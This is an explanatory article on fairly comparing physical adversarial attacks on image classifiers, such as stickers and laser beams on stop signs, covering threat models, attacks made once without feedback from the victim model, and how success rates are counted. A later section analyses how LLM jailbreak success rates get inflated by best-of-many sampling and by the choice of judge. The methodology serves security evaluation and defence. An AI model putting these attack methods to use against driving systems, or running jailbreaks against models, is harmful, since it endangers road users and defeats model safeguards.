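# Comparing physical adversarial attacks fairly: success rate, time cost and one-shot attacks without classifier feedback

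## Physical attacks on image classifiers: how they are made and tested

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real object, the light that falls on it or the camera that films it, intended to make an image-recognition model err. In a well-known case, drivers still recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but a model labels it a speed limit sign. Researchers have tested such attacks since 2016 on models that classify road signs, recognise faces or detect people and vehicles. They usually report a success rate and sometimes a time in seconds. These figures need careful comparison because some attackers search for a new pattern in each scene, some use one fixed pattern everywhere, and some train a program beforehand that responds to each scene immediately.

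### Classifiers, adversarial examples and success

An image classifier scores an image against every class on a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score as the label. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained a classifier on 17 kinds of American road sign and photographed a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it. In a head-on photo from five feet away, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" with a score of 0.64, and "Lane Ends" scored 0.11. An object detector also marks where each object is in the image, and an attack on a detector may aim to remove the object from its output.

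*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly in order to make a model misclassify it. Anyone who has the model can compute such modifications from its gradient, which gives the direction of change for every pixel that raises the error fastest. Models mislabel these inputs far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger. A careful test therefore includes a random control, which applies the same kind of disturbance with randomly chosen parameters, to measure how many errors any disturbance would have caused.

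An attack has untargeted success when the classifier gives any wrong label, and targeted success only when it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. The two rates can differ widely. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it a cash machine, and photographed it 14 times from different distances and angles. The classifier mislabeled the mug in all 14 photographs, but it chose "cash machine" in only ten (71.4%) and "pitcher" in the other four.

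The victim model is the model the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate model is one the attacker holds and uses in the victim's place to prepare the attack. This relies on transfer, meaning that an image that defeats one model often defeats another. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this with a phone app whose model they had not used to prepare their pictures. A query is one input submitted to a model to see its output, and label feedback is knowledge of the class or scores that the victim returned for an attempt. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that an ordinary user of an online recognition service sees labels or scores but not the model's internals. Someone standing beside a road usually sees even less, because the car's computer does not show how it classified a sign. An attack's threat model is the set of such assumptions about what the attacker knows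 and can do.

### Why real objects are harder than pixels

A digital attack alters pixels after the camera has recorded them, while a physical attack acts earlier. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the difficulty of physical attacks to this, because the lens, sensor, distance, angle and illumination all distort the pattern before it reaches the model. Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), groups attacks by whether they interfere with the object, the camera or the space between them, where light-based attacks work.

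The attacker faces other limits too. Eykholt and colleagues note that someone who tampers with a road sign cannot alter the background, which changes as the car moves. Changes too faint for the camera to register have no effect, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately. Physical attacks therefore typically need substantially larger changes than digital ones, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) observes of attacks on traffic signs.

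Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of the camera in 2016. They changed each pixel by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, printed the altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone and tested the same classifier on the digital files and the photographs. One of their methods took a single step along the gradient. Another took many small steps, pushing each image towards the class with the lowest score. The many-step method was far stronger on the digital files, where the classifier labelled only 1.0% of its images correctly, against 36.3% for the one-step method. On the photographs the order reversed, with 60.0% correct for the many-step method and 36.4% for the one-step method. They suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which photography is more likely to destroy. Each figure rests on about a hundred images, but the reversal is large enough to show that a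 ranking of attacks on digital files does not necessarily hold when the images are printed and photographed.

In those tests the camera pointed almost straight at the page, under indoor light. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, varied the distance. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from half a metre and one and a half metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a car several metres from a full-size sign. At the shorter distance a detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of the signs altered by a many-step attack. At the longer distance it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference, although with so few unaltered signs detected there were also few detections for it to prevent. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered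 sign only within a small range of distances, and asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Two other groups produced such patterns in the same year.

### One stop sign, three styles of attack

Suppose a car with a camera is driving towards a stop sign at a junction, and an attacker can shine a beam of light on the sign and adjust a few of the beam's settings. The drive past the sign is one encounter, which yields many video frames, each showing the sign at a different size and angle. Here x is the camera's view of the sign, a is the beam settings, and L(x, a) is the size of the model's error on that view with that beam. Every attacker wants L to be large, but attackers differ in the range of views over which they maximise it and in when they do so.

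In a searched attack, the attacker looks for the settings a that maximise L(x, a) for a single view x. A program tries some settings, queries a model with the result, keeps the settings if the error has grown, and tries again. The attacker has little to compute before the encounter, apart from obtaining a surrogate. The search runs during the encounter, one query after another, while the car keeps moving and the original view goes out of date. An attacker who has a picture of the scene in advance can search earlier, but has to guess which view the car's camera will have.

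According to Yuan and colleagues, attacks that update their adversarial example many times usually produce better examples than attacks that optimise once, but they need more queries and computing time. They recommend optimising once when an attack has to work in real time. In *Embodied Laser Attack*, Sun, Huang and Wei (2023) report that most earlier light-based attacks on traffic signs relied on search, and object that the attacker can't control how long the search takes or whether it succeeds.

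A static attack uses one fixed pattern in every scene. With the beam, the attacker would choose a single group of settings and leave it on; with stickers, the attacker has no other option. The fixed pattern has to survive views that nobody has seen yet, and the standard technique for this is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of viewing conditions. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling between 0.9 and 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. The optimisation then looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

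average over t drawn from T of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is now the unaltered object, t(x′) is the altered one under viewing condition t, P is the model's score for the class the attacker wants, d measures the visible difference between the two, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern. At each step the program draws a fresh sample of conditions and adjusts the pattern to improve the average. A pattern that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels scores well in one sampled view and badly in the rest, so the averaging eliminates it. All of the computation happens before the encounter.

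Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 flat pictures in this way and tested each under 1,000 conditions drawn at random from the same distribution. On average, the classifier returned the chosen class 96.4% of the time. For textures on three-dimensional objects, also in simulation, the average was 83.4%, with some objects far below it. They then made two of the objects with a colour 3D printer and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. The simulated results show that the optimisation worked under the conditions it was given. Only the photographs test whether those conditions resemble real ones, and two objects are a small sample. EOT does not guarantee success for views outside T, and a wider T generally requires a more visible change.

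Eykholt and colleagues, who had full access to the classifier, averaged over real photographs of the sign as well as synthetic changes. Their stickers produced the chosen label in 100% of stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. Averaging may work less well for a beam of light than for a sticker. Sun and colleagues argue that a beam has so few adjustable properties that averaging may find no single setting that works from every position.

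A learned attack replaces the fixed pattern with a function π, called a policy, that turns a view into settings. The attacker chooses π to maximise the average of L(x, π(x)) over many training scenes. Sun and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. Because they assume that an attacker cannot interact with the victim, they computed the reward from several surrogate classifiers. The attacker records and annotates simulated drives and trains the policy before the encounter. During the encounter, a roadside sensor films the car, a small network estimates from the car's position how the sign looks through the car's camera, and the policy returns beam settings for that view. If the sign then appears at a new angle, the policy returns new settings, still without feedback on whether the last ones worked.

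A one-shot attack commits to one action per scene and gets no label feedback on that action. Stickers are one-shot attacks, and so is a learned policy that acts once. A searched attack can also be one-shot if it runs the search on a surrogate classifier and presents only the final result to the victim classifier.

### Digital, simulated and physical tests

The easiest way to test any of these attacks is to paste the pattern onto stored images and classify them. However, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *AdvScene* that a pasted patch can keep facing the camera in views where a real one would be slanted, partly hidden or too small to matter. Photographs of a real altered object avoid this error, but each records only one distance, angle and lighting condition, and driving past a sign repeatedly is laborious and sometimes unsafe. Simulators such as CARLA, a virtual driving environment, let researchers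 vary all three conditions freely, but the simulated streets may not match any real site.

Yuan and Zhang measured part of the gap. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, attached the patch to the object inside the reconstruction and rendered it from new positions. Across seven scenes with matching physical photographs, success rates in the reconstruction agreed with the physical ones to 99.30%, against 93.54% for pasted patches. In close, slanted views, pasting predicted high success where the physical patch almost never worked, an error that the overall figure hides. They also found that the success rate of a patch designed for one view often fell sharply in other views, and that a geometry-aware version of EOT widened the range of views in which patches worked.

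Simulated tests can contain the same flaw. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often render the scene with a blank placeholder on the object and paste the pattern over it afterwards. The pattern then shifts by a pixel or two between frames and lacks the scene's lighting. *ALLUDE* argues that the shifting makes attacks look stronger than they are, while the missing lighting can make a pattern fail. In its tests with varied weather and a moving camera, three published vehicle attacks all became less effective.

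Success rates also usually fall when an attack moves from a simulator to a real object. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports physical success rates between 65.71% and 72.76% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model vehicle, and attributes the decline mainly to CARLA scenes that do not match the test site. Physical tests also include digital steps. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand before classification, and when they cropped at random instead, average targeted success against the same classifier was 70%.

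Most of these experiments test classifiers and detectors, many of them several years old. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that controlled lighting in real scenes also misleads newer kinds of model that combine images with text.

### One success rate, one number of seconds

Whatever the setting, the usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR):

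ASR = test units on which the attack succeeds ÷ all test units counted

Testers may count images, video frames or whole encounters, and they have to decide whether to include those that the model gets wrong without any attack. Eykholt and colleagues left them out. This choice matters in poor conditions. Phute and colleagues found that the object went undetected without an attack in 14 of 100 sampled configurations.

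Time is harder to reduce to one number. Every attack takes time and computation to prepare before the encounter, including data collection and training. It also has a deployment latency, the time from observing the scene to having the attack in place. When Sun and colleagues compared their learned attack with two searched ones, they listed the optimisation time for the searched attacks but only the time for a single strike for their own, leaving out training. A static attack would have shown almost no time in that comparison, since its optimisation ends before the car arrives.

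The attacks also use different information. A search that queries the victim classifier uses its responses to the sign being attacked, whereas a sticker or policy prepared on surrogate models relies on those models' responses to other views. A table that gives only a success rate and a time in seconds for each attack omits these differences, and can favour attacks whose computation happens mostly before timing starts.

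## The one-shot threat model: one attempt, no label from the victim

Attacking a passing car without learning how its classifier responded is harder than trying a pattern, seeing the classifier's output and trying again. To distinguish these cases, a threat model for one-shot attacks must specify what the attacker has before the encounter, what they observe during it, how many actions they may take and what they learn afterwards.

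### What the attacker holds, sees and does

Before the encounter, the attacker may use surrogate models, images of similar scenes, a simulator and plenty of computing time, but may not query the victim model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the usual form of this rule for digital attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogates but cannot query the victim while preparing. *AD²* (2026) applies the same rule to driving systems that turn camera images directly into control signals. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also rules out any later adaptation to the victim.

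During the encounter the attacker may watch the scene, which is not the same as seeing the label. Let o₁, o₂, … be the attacker's successive observations of the scene, a₁, a₂, … the attacker's actions, and y₁, y₂, … the labels that the victim model returns. Without label feedback, the attacker chooses

aₜ from o₁, …, oₜ and a₁, …, aₜ₋₁

and with label feedback, the attacker also uses y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. The laser policy that Sun and colleagues trained meets the first condition. It adapts continually to a moving car, starting each frame after the first from the previous frame's beam settings, but it would behave in exactly the same way if every earlier attempt had failed.

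An attacker who cannot read the victim model's output may still see how the vehicle behaves, which is more informative than the scene alone but less informative than a label. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car drives in front of the victim's car with a large screen on its rear, and uses its own cameras or laser scanners to estimate how the car behind is moving. A swerve gives some evidence of the model's output, but a car may also brake or turn for other reasons. An attacker who changes the screen in response to the victim's movements still has feedback, so testers should report such attacks separately from blind ones.

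A description of a one-shot attack should also state whether the attacker gets one action per frame or one per encounter. In an outdoor test, Sun and colleagues filmed for five seconds at 20 frames a second. In that time, a policy that adjusts a beam on every frame could act 100 times, whereas someone who puts a sticker on the sign acts once. Neither attacker sees the label, and both attacks can be called one-shot, the first per frame and the second per encounter. But the first attacker can fit the beam to each new view and, if a single misread frame counts as success, has 100 chances to cause one.

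After the attack, the tester reads the victim's labels to calculate the success rate, but the attacker must not use them to improve a later attempt within the same test. *RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) applies this protocol to models that answer questions about driving, robotics and other physical scenes. It generates each adversarial case once, offline, with surrogates or other outside models, and submits it once to each victim model.

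*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes the difference in terms of game theory. An attacker who has the model or can query it moves after the defender has chosen a model, and can respond to that choice. An attacker who relies on transfer moves at the same time as the defender, even if the attacker watches the car, because the attacker still responds only to the scene.

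### Where the setting falls among black-box attacks

An attack is black-box if the attacker cannot see inside the victim model, but black-box attackers may know very different amounts. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions. One-shot attacks all have the same query access, which makes the feedback dimension irrelevant, but they can differ on the other two.

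| Dimension | Possible settings | One-shot attack |
|---|---|---|
| Query access before the final input | None, or interactive | None |
| Feedback on each query | Label only, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all classes | Does not apply |
| Overlap of the attacker's data with the victim's training data | None, partial or complete | Varies |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough | Varies |

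An attacker who downloads a model trained on the victim's data benefits from that data without holding it, so Suya and colleagues classify an attack that uses a pretrained surrogate by the surrogate's training data. Most of the no-query attacks they surveyed assume complete overlap with the victim's training data. They found none that assumes plenty of data with partial or no overlap, although they consider this situation common in practice.

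In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that existing transfer attacks inadvertently rely on the victim's training dataset or on knowing how many classes it has, and that the literature therefore misstates how strong black-box attacks are. The laser study is open to a similar objection, since Sun and colleagues trained surrogates and victims on the same collection of German traffic signs and then on their own video frames. Their attacker gets no labels from the victim but trains on the same data, which an attacker facing a carmaker's private training set might not be able to do.

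The "no-box" setting restricts the attacker's data as well as queries. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) took the term from an earlier paper that had not studied the setting in depth. The attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or training set, makes no queries, and holds no model trained on large-scale data. The attacker can only collect a few images of the kind the victim classifies, at most 20 in most of the experiments. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, so Li and colleagues trained networks to redraw images instead. The most effective version trained the network to turn every image of a class into one chosen example of that class, which forced it to learn what distinguishes the classes. Li and colleagues then altered images to disrupt this redrawing and submitted the altered images to other models.

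On a commercial celebrity-recognition service, the altered face images reduced accuracy from 100% to 15.40%, with only ten face images to train each surrogate. An attack prepared on a pretrained face-recognition model did about equally well. This is strong evidence that an attacker can succeed without queries or a large dataset, though only when the images are digital files rather than objects photographed by a camera. Later papers use the term more loosely. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes a "NoBox" attacker who makes no queries but has a pretrained surrogate similar to the victim. The term therefore means that the attacker makes no queries, but it doesn't specify what data the attacker has or limit what the attacker may do during an encounter.

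### Irrevocable decisions

Mladenovic and colleagues also limit the time the attacker has to decide. Their attacker watches a stream of n images and may attack at most k of them. Each image passes once, and the attacker must decide immediately whether to attack it. To estimate whether an image is worth attacking, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model and measures the surrogate's error.

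Choosing the best k items under such conditions is known in mathematics as the k-secretary problem, after an employer who must accept or reject each candidate at the interview. The paper's method, VIRTUAL+, lets the first part of the stream pass and records its k highest values. It then attacks later images whose values match or exceed the lowest value on the list, updating the list as it goes, until the budget runs out.

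They measure such a method by its competitive ratio C, the expected total value of its choices divided by the total value of the best k choices in hindsight. For VIRTUAL+ with k = 2, C is at least 0.427 on long streams. That result assumes that the attacker knows each image's true value, meaning the victim's error on it. If the attacker has only independent estimates from a surrogate, the ratio Cₛ satisfies

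γC ≤ Cₛ ≤ C

where γ is a lower bound on the probability that an image among the k most valuable on the victim also ranks among the top k on the surrogate. With γ = 0.5 and k = 2, the guarantee falls to about 0.21. What the blind attacker needs from a surrogate, then, is agreement with the victim about which images are easiest to attack.

The experiments compared a one-step gradient attack with a generally stronger many-step one, both prepared on the surrogate. The attacker could attack 1,000 images, chosen either at random or with VIRTUAL+. The table gives the percentage of chosen images that the victim misclassified, for ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet).

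| Dataset | One step, random choice | Many steps, random choice | One step, VIRTUAL+ | Many steps, VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 45.7 | 67.9 | 82.9 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet | 65.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 76.4 |

On all three datasets, the many-step attack does better when images are chosen at random, and the one-step attack does better when they are chosen with VIRTUAL+. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that the many-step attack often produces a large error on the surrogate even when it fails on the victim, so the surrogate's error is a poor guide for choosing images.

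The MNIST figures should be read with some caution. The reported upper bound for the many-step attack, where the attacker chooses by the victim's true error, is 49.6%. This is well below the result for random choice, which is hard to reconcile with its being an upper bound. The reversal also depends on the victim. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, the many-step attack led both with random choice (38.7% against 32.5%) and with VIRTUAL+ (94.2% against 91.7%).

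These were digital attacks on models from 2021 or earlier, but they are relevant to any attacker who can choose when to attack. Someone beside a road may let several cars pass before switching on a beam, and that choice can affect the success rate as much as the beam settings. A comparison should therefore either make every attacker act on the same encounters or give them all the same rule for choosing.

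### Equal information for every attack

Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks only within the same threat model, and they illustrate why with an earlier paper that introduced the ODS-RGF attack and compared it with Square Attack. ODS-RGF queries the victim for scores and uses surrogates to decide which changes to try. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using surrogates. ODS-RGF needed fewer queries, but it also had more information, from its surrogates.

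Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid attack that uses the same four surrogates. It prepares an adversarial image on the surrogates, submits it to the victim, and runs Square Attack only if that image fails. The hybrid succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries. Square Attack alone also succeeded on every image but averaged 2,317 queries, while ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. ODS-RGF also benefited from surrogates, but much less than the older Square Attack did once it was adapted to use them.

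In a one-shot comparison, a learned attack that trains on several surrogates and thousands of simulated frames has an advantage over a search that uses one surrogate and one frame. If the learned attack wins, the extra surrogates and frames may be the reason. Before crediting the learned policy, the tester should give the search the same surrogates and frames and adapt it to use them.

The comparison should also include attacks that use less information than the rules allow. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks for an attacker who sees the score of the top class. Their adaptation of Square Attack beat the best published method for that setting, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better than both. Similarly, a static pattern, which ignores the scene, could beat a policy that responds to it.

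### When to stop without an answer

An attacker with label feedback can stop when the victim errs, but a blind attacker can observe only the surrogates, which are a poor guide to success on the victim. Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks on four surrogates with 100 ImageNet images, and after every iteration they tested the images on victims outside that group. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the victims was often still changing. One targeted attack rose from below 20% to nearly 80% success on the victim when they ran it long enough.

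Stopping at the first success on the surrogates would have wasted most of that attack's potential. Watching the surrogates' error is not a reliable way to decide when to stop either. In one targeted test, the error kept falling after success on the victim had levelled off. Against a victim trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten iterations, but the surrogates' error kept changing until the end of the run.

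Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates level off. A tester can do this, but a blind attacker cannot see the victim's success rate, and they leave the search for a better signal to future work. If a tester plots success on the victim and reports the best iteration, the attacker is given victim labels that the threat model rules out, and the resulting figure is an upper bound on what the attacker could have achieved. The same applies to choosing the best of several random starts by looking at the victim's answers.

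### Converting an attack that uses feedback

Many published attacks depend on the victim's answers, and a tester who wants to include one in a one-shot comparison has to convert it.

1. Write down the surrogates, data and simulator available to the attacker, and give them to every attack in the comparison. Keep the victim apart, and reserve at least one further model, neither surrogate nor victim, for validation.
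2. Send every query that the original attack would have made to the surrogates instead. If there are several, combine their scores by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Choose the number of iterations or the time limit on the validation model, using scenes that do not appear in the final test. Apply the same limit to every test scene.
4. Freeze one result per scene. If the search produces several candidates, choose between them by their scores on the surrogates.
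5. Deploy the result once in each test unit. Record the victim's label only for scoring, and count a failure as a failure, without another try.
6. Run a random control with the same number of actions.

If the search runs during the encounter, it may use only views the attacker could have observed by then, and the search time counts towards deployment latency.

*STROKE* (2026) includes a digital test of this kind for an attack that covers small parts of an image. The search was allowed up to 10,000 queries to a source model, and *STROKE* then scored the finished images on other models. The attack transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks and less well between those networks and transformers. In a separate preliminary test with a smartphone camera, the success rate was 46%, against 99% for digital images. A tester comparing physical attacks therefore has to photograph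 the frozen result before scoring it.

A query-based attack keeps some of its success after the conversion. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack made the victim mislabel about 35% of images on its first query, before any answer had come back. Comparing this rate with the converted attack's success rate shows how much the surrogates contributed, and comparing the converted attack's rate with the original attack's shows how much more an attacker gains from the victim's answers.

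Lou and colleagues show why an unoptimised control is necessary. AnyAttack, a learned attack that alters an image in a single pass, had an average success rate of 49.9% across 13 models. Blending the original image with a picture of the intended mistake, without any optimisation, reached 44.8%. The models answered only 67.1% of the cases correctly even when the images were unaltered. Most of AnyAttack's success rate is therefore not evidence that its training helped.

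### How realistic is the absence of feedback?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, call transfer to an unknown system the most realistic threat model for commercial sign recognition, reasoning that the products are closed and there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. By contrast, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that research most commonly assumes the attacker knows the model completely and only the rest of the vehicle's system is unknown.

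One objection to Wang and colleagues is that an attacker can buy the same car as the victim. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of automated lane centring, assumes that the attacker buys or rents the victim's vehicle model, reverse-engineers it and drives it along the target road beforehand to record what its camera sees. Reverse-engineering is possible for at least some products. In *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a Chaos Computer Club talk from December 2023, researchers with physical access to the hardware described how they had extracted code and user data from Tesla's driving computer. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who say only that no general method exists, but it shows that a "closed" product may not stay closed.

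Owning a copy may also give an attacker less than full access. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested a production car and could read only its final labels, without scores, from the car's internal data network. The sign recognition worked only while the car was moving, so getting labels was slow and they could not tune patterns with the car parked in front of a screen. They used another classifier instead, and narrowed about 1,500 candidate signs to about 100 before choosing which to print.

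An attack by someone with a copy can still be one-shot, because they get one attempt in the encounter and don't learn how that car classified the sign. But their preparation no longer relies only on transfer from surrogates. A fair test would report separate results for an attacker with surrogates only, one who can read a copy's labels and one who has extracted the model. Wang and colleagues' assumption fits an attacker who has little money or time, or who doesn't know which car will come. It fits less well if the attacker is well funded and interested in one popular car model.

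An attacker who watches the vehicle can see whether the driver or car fails to stop, but can use that result only in later attempts. A sticker may stay on a sign for weeks, and hundreds of cars may pass it. If the attacker watches them and replaces the sticker whenever they stop, each encounter is one-shot, but the series is a slow search with feedback. A success rate measured late in such a series is comparable with a blind attack's only if the tester also reports how many earlier encounters the attacker watched.

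## What a success rate measures when there is only one attempt

An attack success rate is an estimate, from a limited set of test scenes, of how often an attack would succeed on scenes of that kind. Two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Adding patients would not make those figures comparable. In tests of adversarial attacks, the corresponding mistake is to compare a success rate for one attempt with a success rate for many.

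### One attempt or any of K attempts

Let s(i, a) equal 1 if action a makes the victim model err on scene i, and 0 if it does not. An attacker who commits to one action aᵢ on each of n scenes has the success rate

ASR₁ = (1/n) × sum over scenes of s(i, aᵢ)

If the attacker may try K actions on each scene and needs only one of them to work, the rate is

ASR_K = (1/n) × sum over scenes of max[ s(i, aᵢ₁), …, s(i, aᵢK) ]

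The success rate of a search that queries the victim model and stops when the label changes is ASR_K. Stopping early skips only the attempts that would have followed a success, so it saves queries without changing the rate. Although the search ends with one pattern, it is not a single attempt, because the attacker tried up to K patterns and needed the victim's labels to identify the one that worked.

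Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p = 7%, the chance of at least one success is about 52% in ten independent attempts and about 61% in thirteen. The thirteen-attempt figure is higher than that of a rival attack that succeeds 60% of the time in one attempt, even though the rival is more than eight times as likely to succeed when each gets a single attempt. With thirteen independent attempts, the rival would almost always succeed at least once.

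The formula assumes that all scenes are equally easy to attack. With a 7% chance per attempt in every scene, the success rate after ten attempts would be 52%. If the average chance is still 7% but varies between scenes, the ten-attempt rate is lower. For example, if half the scenes have a 14% chance per attempt and the other half have none, it is 39%. If every attempt succeeds in 7 scenes out of 100 and no attempt succeeds in the rest, it stays at 7%.

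*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The K-attempt formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) is equivalent to

1 − [β / (α+β)] × [(β+1) / (α+β+1)] × … × [(β+K−1) / (α+β+K−1)]

With α = 0.7 and β = 9.3, the average chance of success is again 7%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40%. To estimate α and β, a tester has to make several attempts on each scene, because with one attempt per scene a tester can estimate the average but not how much the scenes differ.

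In a real search, the attempts also depend on one another. If a search keeps each beam setting that increases the model's error, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first, in which case the formula underestimates the success rate. It overestimates the rate when a search gets stuck among poor settings. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore treats a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. For a search-based attack on a camera, the tester can plot the measured success rate against the number of attempts instead of extrapolating from the first.

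### Evidence from tests of language models

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 examine success rates for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets the model to answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 responses per request and using a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the 31% came from one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings of the model, but the rate of at least one success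 in 49 responses rose as the settings made the responses more varied. They concluded that most of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat simple repetition. An earlier study had reported an 88% success rate for its best attack on one model, with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same requests unaltered, 50 times each, and reached 83%. They used a different judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success), so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure what the attack added. But the result is good evidence that a success rate over many attempts should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of attempts.

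Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The first attack succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response per request, and the second on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers gave the first attack five responses and the second only one search of up to five rounds, the rates became 66% and 16%. They changed how the searches were arranged as well as the number of responses, and they didn't repeat the whole experiment, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

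The choice of judge affected the success rate even more. One attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when Nguyen and colleagues counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another language model scored whether the response was specific and convincing. Many responses didn't refuse the request but didn't answer it either.

A judge can also distort a comparison if it makes different kinds of errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as

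expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α now stands for the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors lean towards success on one system and towards failure on the other.

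In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied judges that may give different verdicts on the same response. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the rates no longer fell. The attacks kept the same ranking under the stricter rule, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the attempts for two attacks in different ways. A rule that applies equally to every attack may thus change all the rates without changing their order.

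### What carries over to cameras

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for cameras, so a search should be compared with a random baseline that gets the same number of attempts. If a random beam has a 3% chance of causing an error, thirteen independent random beams have a 33% chance of causing at least one. A search that reaches 61% in thirteen attempts is 28 percentage points above chance, rather than the 58 points suggested by comparing it with a single random beam.

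A language model usually draws its words at random, so the same request can succeed on the second try, but an ordinary image classifier gives the same label each time it receives the same file. A new attempt on the classifier requires a new pattern or a new photograph, and a moving camera supplies new photographs without any effort by the attacker. Success in any of K attempts can be the right measure of risk for jailbreaks, because one harmful response may be all the attacker wants, whereas one misread frame in a hundred may have no effect on a car.

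Judges are less of a problem for image classifiers, because the tester knows what the sign is and can compare it with the label. For detectors, the tester must also decide how accurate a detection has to be. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, pasted adversarial patches onto pictures of people and tested 11 models that draw boxes around them. When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5, the attack succeeded on 20.1% of eligible images for Qwen3-VL-2B and 55.2% for PaliGemma 2-3B, two models that combine images and text. At a threshold of 0.9, the rates were 95.6% and 68.6%, so Qwen3-VL-2B went from looking more robust than PaliGemma 2-3B to looking less robust. Qwen3-VL-2B always drew a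 box, but many of its boxes were slightly misplaced and counted as errors only under the stricter threshold.

### Which scenes belong in the denominator

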